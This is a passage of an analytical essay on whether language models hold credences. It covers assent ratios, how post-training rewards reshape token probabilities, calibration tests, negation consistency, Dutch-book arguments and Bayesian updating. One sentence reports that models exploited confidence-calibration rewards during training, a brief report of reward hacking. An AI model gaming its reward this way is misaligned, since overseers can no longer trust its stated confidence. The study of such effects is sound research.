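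Hofweber and colleagues raise an objection to the first way themselves. Human raters reward what they believe to be true. If most raters share a misconception, a model scores higher by repeating it, so a false answer would fully meet the standard set by the reward. They also note that a camera may connect a model only to how things look, and that philosophers have the same worry about human perception. They leave open what exactly makes truth the standard for a state.

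Rewarding checked answers, as developers do when training reasoning models, seems to avoid some of this, since the answer to an arithmetic problem is right or wrong whatever a rater thinks. But the argument against pretrained models may also apply to post-trained ones. Accurate states are useful in pretraining because they help predict text, and in post-training because they help earn reward, though only when the reward favours the truth. If being useful for something else disqualifies the states of a pretrained model, it is unclear why it doesn't disqualify those of a post-trained one. It might disqualify people's beliefs too, if our ancestors evolved accurate beliefs because these helped them survive.

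One could answer that selection for accuracy is enough to make truth the standard, even if accuracy serves some further end. Truth would then be the standard for human beliefs and for those of post-trained models. But training on text in which falsehoods cluster also selects for states that track the truth, so truth might be the standard for some states of pretrained models too. On this answer, the difference between pretrained and post-trained models looks like a matter of degree, which depends on how strongly each stage of training favours truth over what people say.

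Combining the truth standard with the assent ratio also creates a problem. The ratio exists for any model that assigns probabilities to tokens, which Hofweber and colleagues regard as an advantage. In the example of the false claim, it gives a pretrained model a credence of 0.9, but on their account that model has no beliefs, so the 0.9 can't be the strength of one. They do add the condition that we can speak of belief in the model at all, but the formula then measures credence only in models that some other argument has already shown to have beliefs. Post-training might even turn the ratio for a particular question from a fact about text into a credence while leaving it at 0.74.

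### When the two arguments meet

Hofweber and colleagues think a language model could come to have beliefs mainly through post-training that rewards truthful answers. According to Wagner and Abend, the same training stops token probabilities from showing how confident a model should be. If both are right, a pretrained model has finely graded probabilities but no beliefs, and a post-trained model may have beliefs whose strength its probabilities no longer express. Replacing raters with checked answers makes this worse. It ties the reward more closely to the truth, but a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one also favours putting all the probability on the best guess.

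The conflict is less severe if the developer penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. Suppose the model doesn't distinguish between a group of questions, and let $c$ be the share of them for which "Yes" is correct. Suppose also that the pretrained model's assent ratio for these questions is $c$. With a reward of 1 or 0, "Yes" earns $c$ on average and "No" earns $1-c$, so under the usual penalty with weight $\beta$, ideal training adds $(2c-1)/\beta$ to the log-odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, a share of 0.6 gives an assent ratio of 0.92, a share of 0.7 gives 0.992, and a share of 0.9 gives 0.99996. A higher ratio still indicates a better-supported answer. Someone who knew $\beta$ could in principle calculate $c$ from the ratio, but the differences at the top of the scale are tiny, and real training is neither ideal nor uniform across topics.

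Supervised fine-tuning is a better solution, because its penalty is the cross-entropy. If the example answers come from a key of correct answers, 60 of the hundred indistinguishable questions have the answer "Yes", and the ideal probability is 0.6. Hofweber and colleagues allow that tuning on a dataset selected for truth could give a model beliefs, so training on such a key would meet both demands. But if an expert with the same information as the model instead wrote her best guess for each question, all hundred answers would be "Yes" and the ideal probability would be 1. Wagner and Abend are referring to this second kind of data when they classify instruction tuning as response prediction.

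So the conflict comes from rewarding best guesses, not from post-training as such. Whether it affects a given model depends on details of the data and the reward that developers often don't publish.

### Rewards for calibrated answers

Some researchers have changed the reward so that a model gains by being honest about its uncertainty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model write an answer together with a confidence $q$, and adds a proper scoring rule to the reward for being correct. With the Brier score as the rule, an answer that has a probability $c$ of being right earns on average

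$$c - \bigl[c(1-q)^2 + (1-c)q^2\bigr]$$

This is highest when $q = c$, where it equals $c^2$. For the coin, "heads" with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36, and "tails" with a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16. The best policy is therefore to say "heads" every time and state a confidence of 60%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports a proof that, more generally, for a certain class of scoring rules the model should give the most probable answer with a calibrated confidence. The stated probability is then calibrated, but the token probability of "heads" is still 1, as Wagner and Abend would expect.

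The restriction to certain scoring rules is important. If the logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier score, answering "heads" with a confidence of 0.6 earns $0.6 - 0.67 = -0.07$ on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately absurd answer with a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of rewards, in which the bonus for correctness can depend on the confidence, and finds that models exploited such rewards on practical datasets when trained for correctness and calibration together.

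Another reward acts on the probabilities of the answers themselves. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), on systems that choose among fixed options, describes a method that samples an option $a$ and gives it the reward

$$r_a = c_a - p_a$$

where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $p_a$ is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the model gives "heads" a probability of 0.8 when the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Choosing "heads" then earns $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$ on average, and choosing "tails" earns $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$, so training shifts probability toward "tails". At 0.6 both options earn 0 on average and the shifting stops. The expected effect on the weights is the same as that of reducing the Brier score, up to a constant factor.

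*SanSi* (2026) trained a decision model with a reward of this kind and compared it with ordinary supervised training. In three runs, the two methods differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point, and the reward gave slightly better calibration each time. *Narrow Decision Models* favors applying the scoring rule directly whenever the correct answer is known, because this has the same optimum without sampling noise.

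With these rewards, training for truth can leave token probabilities graded, even when it uses reinforcement learning. A model trained this way on checked answers would meet Hofweber and colleagues' condition for belief about as well as any other post-trained model, and its ideal probability of "Yes" would be the chance that "Yes" is correct. But both examples are specialised systems with a fixed list of options. A general chatbot can answer in countless ways, and its developers also reward it for tone, length and helpfulness, any of which could shift the probability of "Yes" even if the evidence stayed the same.

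## Testing the numbers against the truth

Even when developers don't publish how they trained a model, anyone with access to its probabilities and a set of questions with known answers can check how well the probabilities match how often the model is right. This test of calibration shows whether a user can take a ratio of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right. It is harder to tell whether the test also shows that the model has a credence of 0.8.

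### Running a calibration test

The researcher records the model's assent ratio for each claim and groups claims with similar ratios into bins. She then compares the average ratio in each bin with the share of its claims that are true. Here is an invented example with 1,000 claims, 200 in each bin.

| Average assent ratio | Share of claims true | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
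| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

$$ECE = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert a_b - r_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, $a_b$ is the share that are true and $r_b$ is the average ratio. In the example the error is 0.08, and most of it comes from the top two bins, where the model is overconfident. The gaps in the other three bins could easily be due to chance. Since the formula ignores the direction of each gap, chance errors don't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.02 on a test of this size.

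Many studies bin answers by the probability of the model's preferred answer instead of the assent ratio, which can hide a bias toward "Yes". Suppose a model gives half of the claims a ratio of 0.8 and the other half a ratio of 0.2, and 70% of the first group and 10% of the second are true. Its preferred answer always has a probability of 0.8, and is right 70% of the time when it is "Yes" and 90% of the time when it is "No". That averages to 80%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, although its assent ratios are 0.10 too high in both groups. Binning by the ratio is therefore better for measuring credences in particular claims.

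Errors can also cancel within a bin. If 95% of the history claims assigned a probability of 0.85 are true but only 75% of the chemistry claims are, an even mix of the two will show no gap between probability and accuracy.

### Early results on pretrained models

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four pretrained Anthropic models, with 800 million to 52 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks, and several other tests. Each prompt listed the options with letters, and the model's confidence in an option was the probability of its letter. The larger models were well calibrated in this format, and worked examples in the prompt improved calibration. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because even the largest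 model chose that option too rarely.

They also ran a true-or-false version, which is closer to the assent ratio. They paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a random wrong one, and asked whether the proposed answer was true. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) method applied this format to the model's own answers to open questions. These were harder to judge than answers written by people, perhaps because a model often gives its own mistakes a high probability. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Twenty examples improved its calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more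 often than its answers in general.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the same model before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model's confidence generally matched its chance of being right, but post-training made this calibration significantly worse. This probably wasn't because the model lost knowledge, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried. Post-training also greatly improved the model's results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

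### Why predicting text can produce calibration

It isn't obvious why a model trained to predict tokens should be calibrated about the meaning of its answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose an explanation. They group a model's answers by meaning and take the probability of the largest group as its confidence. Suppose that on questions where this confidence is 0.7, the answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then reduce its training penalty by lowering the probability of every wording of its preferred answer until the total was 0.6. Moving from 0.7 to 0.6 would save, on average,

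$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty.

They then assume that pretraining makes any improvement the network can easily learn. This improvement is easy to learn only if the network can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give its preferred answer. It doesn't need to predict whether that answer is correct. They prove only weaker versions of these two steps, so the explanation rests largely on experiments.

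Nakkiran and colleagues tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama-family models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on two sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a full sentence. Size made no clear difference to calibration, and even models with under a billion weights did well.

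They also tested the proposed mechanism by adding a small component to several Qwen models and training it to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give. The models tended to be well calibrated where these predictions were good.

The theory applies only to questions like those in the training text, where the usual answer is right about as often as the text suggests. Nakkiran and colleagues expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, for example.

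### After post-training, and after reasoning

The explanation relies on the cross-entropy penalty, so it doesn't predict calibration after reinforcement learning. Many of the post-trained models in the same experiments were overconfident. In the clearest comparison, the pretrained version of Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on example responses were both better calibrated than a third version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. This fits the earlier analysis of training, in which cross-entropy preserves graded probabilities, unlike rewards for the best response.

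Reasoning also disrupted calibration on mathematical problems. Pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident. On the easier set of problems, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but many of the samples often disagreed with it. For example, if 60% of a model's reasoning paths lead to the correct answer and the rest lead to scattered wrong answers, the most common answer is right nearly every time, but the measured confidence is only 0.6. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on the easier problems, but they were overconfident on the harder ones.

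Poorly calibrated probabilities can still help tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 post-trained models on five multiple-choice tests and found that most were clearly overconfident. They also measured discrimination using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. GPT-4 Turbo scored 86%, Llama 3 70B scored 82%, and the weakest model, Falcon 7B, scored 52%.

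Among the models Plaut and colleagues tested, those that answered more questions correctly were also better at giving right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.83, but they weren't reliably better calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) had earlier found better calibration in the more capable model, but it compared only one pair of models on one kind of exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Plaut and colleagues' larger sample suggests that greater ability alone won't fix calibration, although all their models are now more than two years old, and none was a reasoning model of the current kind.

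### Correcting the scale

If a model discriminates well but is overconfident, a researcher can try to correct its probabilities. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a constant, called the temperature, chosen to fit questions with known answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of one post-trained model on three different tests. For a yes-or-no question, this correction changes an assent ratio of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.95 to 0.76.

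*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) calibrates a post-trained model without known answers by aligning its confidence with that of a pretrained model. This reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. For a post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, tested on medical questions, the error fell from 25.2% to 5.4%. The pretrained model used for GPT-4o was Gemma-3-12B, which comes from a different developer. The adjusted number is therefore a questionable measure of GPT-4o's own credence, though it can still help someone decide whether to trust an answer.

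A correction that works on new questions can still fail on new subjects. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) fitted a correction to 240 scenarios with known probabilities, then tested it on new scenarios of the same kind. The correct average probability of a "bull" state in the new scenarios was 0.40. The correction raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 0.18 to 0.35 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.16 to 0.38.

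Transfer between subjects looks less promising. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, studied two much older models, BERT and RoBERTa. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on data like the training data, but for unfamiliar data they recommended training the models to be less certain. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model to predict which questions it could answer. After training on trivia alone, the model could still tell easy arithmetic questions from hard ones, with an AUROC of 93%, but its probabilities were often wrong, with an average Brier score of 0.194. Training on several tasks, including arithmetic, reduced that score to 0.042.

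### A defect, or a different kind of number?

Overconfidence after post-training has two main interpretations. One is that the model has credences and post-training has made them too extreme. The other is Wagner and Abend's view that the probabilities were never supposed to match the chance of being right. They count the widespread finding of overconfidence as evidence for their account, because training for best guesses should produce overconfidence.

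The Mistral comparison is what they would expect, but preference training could still have damaged the model's credences, just as constant praise might make a person too sure of herself.

A better test is to fit one temperature to questions in one subject, such as history, and apply it to others, such as law and chemistry. If this restores calibration in every subject, the model's graded information has survived post-training and only its scale has changed, which would support efforts to recover credences from the model. If each subject needs its own temperature, a ratio of 0.95 doesn't represent the same degree of confidence in law as in chemistry, and the case for reading it as a credence is much weaker.

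But success wouldn't refute Wagner and Abend. In the earlier example of rewarding correct answers, questions for which "Yes" is correct 60%, 70% and 90% of the time ended up with assent ratios of 0.92, 0.992 and 0.99996. Dividing all the log-odds by 5.7 gives 0.60, 0.70 and 0.86, so a single temperature corrects most of the error even when the training rewards only best guesses. Wagner and Abend can accept that the probabilities contain information about the chance of being right, while denying that the probabilities equal that chance.

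Suppose a model gives a date of birth a probability of 0.99, but such dates are right only 70% of the time. The 0.99 could be an inflated credence, or it could only be the result of always giving the best guess. Calibration data alone can't distinguish these cases, because the questions, answers and probabilities may be identical in both, so one has to look at something besides the answer. If the model's credence is inflated, it should also act nearly certain, for example by declining an easy chance to look the date up. If it is only giving its best guess, it could repeat the same date every time and still take the chance to check.

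### What calibration says about belief

Kadavath and colleagues write that if a model's true-or-false answers are better than chance, and especially if they are calibrated, P(True) indicates whether the model believes an answer is valid. Beating chance matters because a model can be calibrated without telling true claims from false ones at all.

Three hypothetical models are tested on the same claims, 60% of which are true. The first gives every claim a probability of 0.6. The second gives 0.9 to half of the claims, of which 90% are true, and 0.3 to the other half, of which 30% are true. The third, adapted from an example by Plaut and colleagues, gives 0.9 to every true claim and 0.8 to every false one.

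| Model | Calibration error | AUROC | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 50% | 0.24 |
| 0.9 or 0.3 | 0 | 81% | 0.15 |
| 0.9 if true, 0.8 if false | 0.38 | 100% | 0.26 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated but discriminates nothing. The third has the worst calibration and the worst Brier score, yet it separates the true claims from the false ones without a single mistake. The Brier score combines the two qualities. If all the claims in a bin have the same ratio, its average is

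$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(r_b-a_b)^2 + \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,a_b(1-a_b)$$

The first term measures miscalibration, and the second measures how mixed the bins are. The third model's score comes entirely from the first term, so a correction could reduce it to 0. The first model's score comes entirely from the second term, so no rescaling can lower it.

Calibration also depends on which claims the researcher chooses. If she adds true claims until they make up 80% of the set, the first model's calibration error rises from 0 to 0.20, even though the model hasn't changed. A model's credence that Fincher directed Fight Club shouldn't depend on which other claims are in the set.

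A credence can be miscalibrated. If a quiz player is 95% sure of each of her answers but right only 70% of the time, we call her overconfident because her credences are too high, which presupposes that she has them. Likewise, a model's overconfidence doesn't by itself show that it lacks credences.

Calibration isn't sufficient either, even together with good discrimination. A program that copies a good weather forecaster's published probabilities will be exactly as calibrated and discriminating as she is, but it has no beliefs about the weather. Recalibration makes it even easier to get calibrated numbers without beliefs. A researcher could sort claims by word count, find the share of true ones at each length, and report that share for new claims of the same kind. The numbers would be roughly calibrated, but nobody would call them credences. If a researcher has fitted a model's probabilities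 to known answers, good calibration on similar questions mostly shows that the fit worked.

Calibration is better evidence when nobody fitted or trained for it, particularly if it holds within each subject and the probabilities also separate true claims from false ones well. The probabilities then contain graded information about which claims are true, as a well-informed person's credences would. For pretrained models, however, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the same result to training on text prediction. If a model would be calibrated whether or not it had beliefs, its calibration gives little reason to think that it has them.

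Questions that most people get wrong would be a better test, because a model that only matched the frequency of answers in text should do badly on them. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the answers with letters, but the format may explain this. A question with lettered options looks like part of an exam, and the answer printed after an exam question is usually correct, so a good predictor of text might give the true answer a high probability without believing it.

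## Testing whether the numbers are consistent with one another

Unlike a calibration test, a consistency test doesn't need questions with known answers, because the laws of probability restrict how credences in related claims can fit together, whatever the facts are. If a model's assent ratio is 0.7 for the claim that Fincher directed Fight Club and 0.5 for the claim that he didn't, the two ratios are inconsistent as credences because they sum to more than 1. It is harder to tell whether the model's beliefs are mistaken or the ratios don't measure its beliefs.

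### Asking about the negation

The test takes two separate prompts. After a single question the shares of assent and dissent sum to 1 by construction, so a researcher who counted dissent from p as belief in not-p would find every model perfectly consistent. She has to ask "Is it the case that Fincher didn't direct Fight Club?" as a new question, calculate a second assent ratio, and see how far the sum is from 1:

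$$g = cr(p) + cr(\neg p) - 1$$

Here $\neg p$ stands for not-p. A positive gap, such as the 0.2 above, means the model affirms too much across the two questions, and a negative gap means it denies too much.

The negative question needs careful wording, because "No" could mean agreement or disagreement. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) uses "Is it true that the label is not X?" instead of "Is the label not X?", which people can hear as a leading question.

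Hofweber and colleagues do not make consistency between a claim and its negation part of their definition of credence. They regard it as at best a norm of rationality that $as(\neg p) = ds(p)$, meaning that the model assents to the negation exactly as strongly as it dissents from the claim. A model can therefore violate this norm and still have credences. They need this separation because no model could violate the norm if the definition guaranteed consistency. One could easily write a definition that did so, by averaging the ratio for p with 1 minus the ratio for not-p. Ratios of 0.7 for p and 0.5 for not-p would then become 0.6 and 0.4, and every model would pass the negation test.

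Their equation is stricter than the test itself. In the worked example, assent has a probability of 0.58 and dissent 0.20, so assent's share of the two is 0.74. Suppose the model avoids the negative question more often, giving assent a probability of 0.10 and dissent 0.29. The ratio for not-p is then 0.26, and the two credences sum to 1, but the equation fails because assent to not-p (0.10) doesn't equal dissent from p (0.20). The sum of the ratios is the better test for judging credences because it doesn't depend on how often the model avoids the question.

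### Bets and accuracy

Probabilism is the view that credences ought to obey the probability axioms. One argument for it supposes that an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true, at a price in dollars equal to its credence in the claim. If its credences are 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p, it will buy both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not p is true. If both credences are 0.4, it will sell both tickets for 80 cents and then owe $1, which again loses it 20 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent is safe from Dutch books exactly when some probability distribution fits all its credences.

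The Dutch book argument assumes that the agent treats its credences as fair prices for both buying and selling bets, and that it will accept a package of bets if it would accept each one alone. Jackson's Zen monk, who doesn't care about any outcome, breaks the first assumption. A chatbot that answers a yes-or-no question hasn't offered to trade at any price. Someone could build a trading system that uses the model's numbers as prices, but its losses would show only that the numbers are bad prices, not that the model has irrational beliefs. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses guaranteed profit as a measure of inconsistency. It describes this inconsistency as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match any "true" beliefs.

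The philosopher James Joyce (1998) argued from accuracy instead of money. Compare the Brier scores of two pairs of credences, where lower is better.

| Credences in p and not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The second pair is more accurate by 0.02 in both cases, so the agent could improve its accuracy without learning anything about p. In general, lowering both credences by $g/2$ improves the score by $g^2/2$ whether p is true or false. Joyce proved that any credences that violate the axioms have a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible situation; coherent credences have no such alternative.

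This argument assumes that the believer aims at the truth, so Hofweber and colleagues apply it to models post-trained for truthfulness, not to models that have only been pretrained.

Joyce's argument depends on how accuracy is scored, as well as on the model aiming at the truth. Suppose training rewards right answers. If p is true, a model with the incoherent ratios 0.7 and 0.5 answers 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 of the two questions correctly on average. A model with the coherent ratios 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.6 + 0.6, which is also 1.2. If p is false, both pairs earn 0.8, so this reward gives the model no reason to prefer the coherent pair. The reward favours ratios of 1 and 0, which are coherent, but only because the model always gives its best guess. Joyce's argument applies fully to a post-trained model only if its reward resembles the Brier score or another proper scoring rule.

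### How consistent are models?

Li and colleagues ran the closest test of the assent ratio. They took 160 items, either pairs of sentences or medical research questions with background text, each of which has exactly one of three labels. In the sentence pairs, the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, whether each label applied and whether it didn't, which gave 480 negation pairs. They measured its confidence both from the normalised first-token probabilities of "yes" and "no" and from the probabilities it stated in text. For comparison, they also tested Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text.

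| Method | Average size of gap | Average gap | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.293 | −0.264 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, stated probabilities | 0.122 | +0.054 | 10 | 47 |
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 1 | 31 |

An average gap of 0.293 is very large, since two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 would differ by 0.333 on average. The label with the highest ratio was the reference label for 56% of the items, against 33% by chance, so the token probabilities contained information about the right answer even though they were inconsistent with one another.

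Some of the gap comes from a general bias against answering yes. Since exactly one of the three labels applies, coherent credences must average one third for the labels and two thirds for their negations. Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.24 and 0.50. When Li and colleagues replaced "not X" with "either Y or Z", which means the same here, the average fell further, to 0.43, so the word "not" can't explain the whole shortfall. However, they had no control for paraphrase, and the probabilities for the two wordings of the same complement differed by 0.106 on average. Some of the apparent incoherence may therefore come from the sensitivity to wording that affects any single question. They also turned off the model's reasoning, so the result applies only to its immediate answers.

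Results for smaller models are mixed. In the single-author preprint *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) read token probabilities from three Qwen2.5 chat models and one other model, using yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, had a median negation gap of 0.94 on the Russian questions and 0.33 on the English ones. For the 7-billion-weight model, the gaps were 0.08 and 0.21. This larger model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but less consistent about which of two mountains is higher or which of two rivers is longer.

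Its good results call for caution because nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. A model that gives p a probability of 1 and not-p a probability of 0 passes the test whether or not p is true. Dragonevskiy concludes that some of the apparent gain in consistency with model size only reflects growing overconfidence. The other model, SmolLM3-3B, was much more confident about real things than about invented ones, as it should be. Anyone who reports a small gap should therefore also report how extreme the credences are.

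A researcher who reads probabilities off completed sentences, instead of asking the model a question, will find large gaps that have nothing to do with belief. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small pretrained model assigns "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.00003 after "A computer is an". These sum to far less than 1 because the probability is divided among the many things that a computer isn't. But the model gives "airplane" about 170 times more probability in the true sentence than in the false one. Richardson and colleagues rescale token probabilities to allow for the number of plausible continuations. Pretrained models still did badly on their tests of negation, mutual exclusion and consistency, and larger models did worse than smaller ones on some constraints.

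Negation is only the simplest relation between claims. Andrews and Sarkar use a measure that covers any set of related events:

$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's stated probability for event $i$, $b_i$ is the amount bet on it (negative for a bet against), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The result, $\ell$, is the largest profit a gambler can guarantee per dollar staked. The probabilities can also be made coherent by changing each one by at most $\ell$, and no smaller limit is enough. For a claim and its negation, $\ell$ is half the difference between the sum of their probabilities and 1, so 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.10.

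Researchers asked 15 models for probabilities about a stock's next-day return, using 100 combinations of stock and date. They asked about each of 14 overlapping ranges of returns in a fresh session. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small change in either direction, which is 0.0334 more than the sum of the first two. The average profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting such inconsistencies ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The more consistent models tended to be more accurate, but the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

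GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation doesn't explain most of its inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks made the inconsistency much worse. Those that raised it significantly included one in which a user said her phone battery was at 70% and another in which she said her gut put the probability "around 70%". Asking about all 14 ranges in one prompt reduced the guaranteed profit almost to what rounding alone would produce. This suggests that the model can give consistent probabilities when asked for them together, but that its separate answers don't come from one stored, consistent set.

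### Text in the prompt as evidence

Coherence also restricts how credences should respond to evidence. By Bayes' theorem, when a believer learns $x$, the log-odds between two hypotheses $c_1$ and $c_2$ should change by the logarithm of how much better $c_1$ predicted $x$:

$$\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

Hofweber and colleagues doubt that this norm applies to current language models. People get evidence by observing the world or learning from others in conversation, but a language model has no perception, and it is unclear what would count as evidence for it. Developers can change its beliefs by fine-tuning it or editing its weights. These changes come from outside and aren't a rational response by the model, although the resulting beliefs should still be coherent.

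Several studies treat text in the prompt as evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used token probabilities from pretrained models in five families, with up to about 15 billion weights. In one example, they measured the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" after "My favourite author is", with and without the earlier sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They also measured the probability of that sentence after each author's name. Measurements like these gave both sides of Bayes' theorem for 6,460 combinations of alternatives (such as the two authors), evidence and preceding conversation. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides.

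The correlation coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen2.5 model, and it rose steadily with size. But a correlation ignores how far the credences move, so a model that always moved them a tenth of the correct distance would still score 1. All the models moved their credences too little. For Llama 3.1 8B the average change was 0.46 times what Bayes' theorem required, so evidence that should raise a credence from 0.50 to 0.88 would raise it only to about 0.71. Imran and colleagues suspect that this is related to the evidence sentences being far less probable than the names.

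These results provide little evidence about belief. The sentence about Jane Austen concerns the speaker's taste, and a model could pass by learning how people's remarks about their tastes relate to one another. The models are also all pretrained, so on Hofweber and colleagues' account they have no beliefs. Imran and colleagues leave open whether the token probabilities are a good proxy for beliefs that could guide action, and suggest running the test on untrained networks as a control.

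Text in the prompt only sometimes changes a chat model's confidence the way evidence should. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) measured the confidence of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o from stated probabilities, token probabilities and repeated sampling. Helpful passages raised confidence by all three methods. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence rose from 0.925 without a passage to 0.986 with one. A passage about a different question lowered it to 0.861, though it should have had no effect. When the prompt also included contradictory versions of half the helpful passage's sentences, average stated confidence was 0.977, nearly as high as with the helpful passage alone.

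Bayes' theorem is hard to apply to this design because Kim and colleagues averaged the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and a passage can change the answer. When misleading passages reduced GPT-4o's stated confidence to 0.875, the model may have become less sure of its old answer or switched to a new one. The assent ratio avoids this problem because the proposition stays the same before and after the evidence.

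Another test uses the model's own answers, which give it no new information about the world and so should not change its probabilities on average. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.7, answers, and then faces the same question again with its answer still in view. If answering "A" raises the probability to 0.8, answering "B" has to lower it to about 0.47, so that the expected value, $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.47$, is still 0.70. This is the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested it on multiple-choice questions using exact probabilities for the options. The probabilities drifted at first, violating the property, but settled down after enough repetitions. This casts some doubt on the assent ratio, which is the probability before any repetition, when the paper found the drift.

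Hofweber and colleagues' doubt may be out of date, since they count learning from others in conversation as a source of evidence for people, and a prompt looks much like conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) goes further by adapting the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to games, where the evidence is another player's move. Researchers can also run these tests without settling the dispute. The model's weights are the same with and without the evidence, so the tests compare its credences in $p$ with its credences in $p$ on the supposition of $x$. Bayes' theorem constrains such conditional credences at a single time, and Hofweber and colleagues accept norms of that kind for suitably trained models. The tests can't establish that a model keeps any belief it forms this way, since the evidence is gone when the next user starts a new conversation.

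Treating every sentence in a prompt as evidence is still a problem. If a prompt begins "Bananas are blue", the model could give a higher probability to "Yes, bananas are blue" because it is treating the prompt as the opening of a fantasy story, rather than treating the statement as evidence about bananas.

### Coherent beliefs from contradictory text

Inconsistency in a pretrained model may not be a fault, because its training text contradicts itself. Hofweber and colleagues argue that such a model is supposed to learn its data, so it should not be required to be coherent. They say that if the data are incoherent enough, its credences in p and in not-p could both exceed 0.5.

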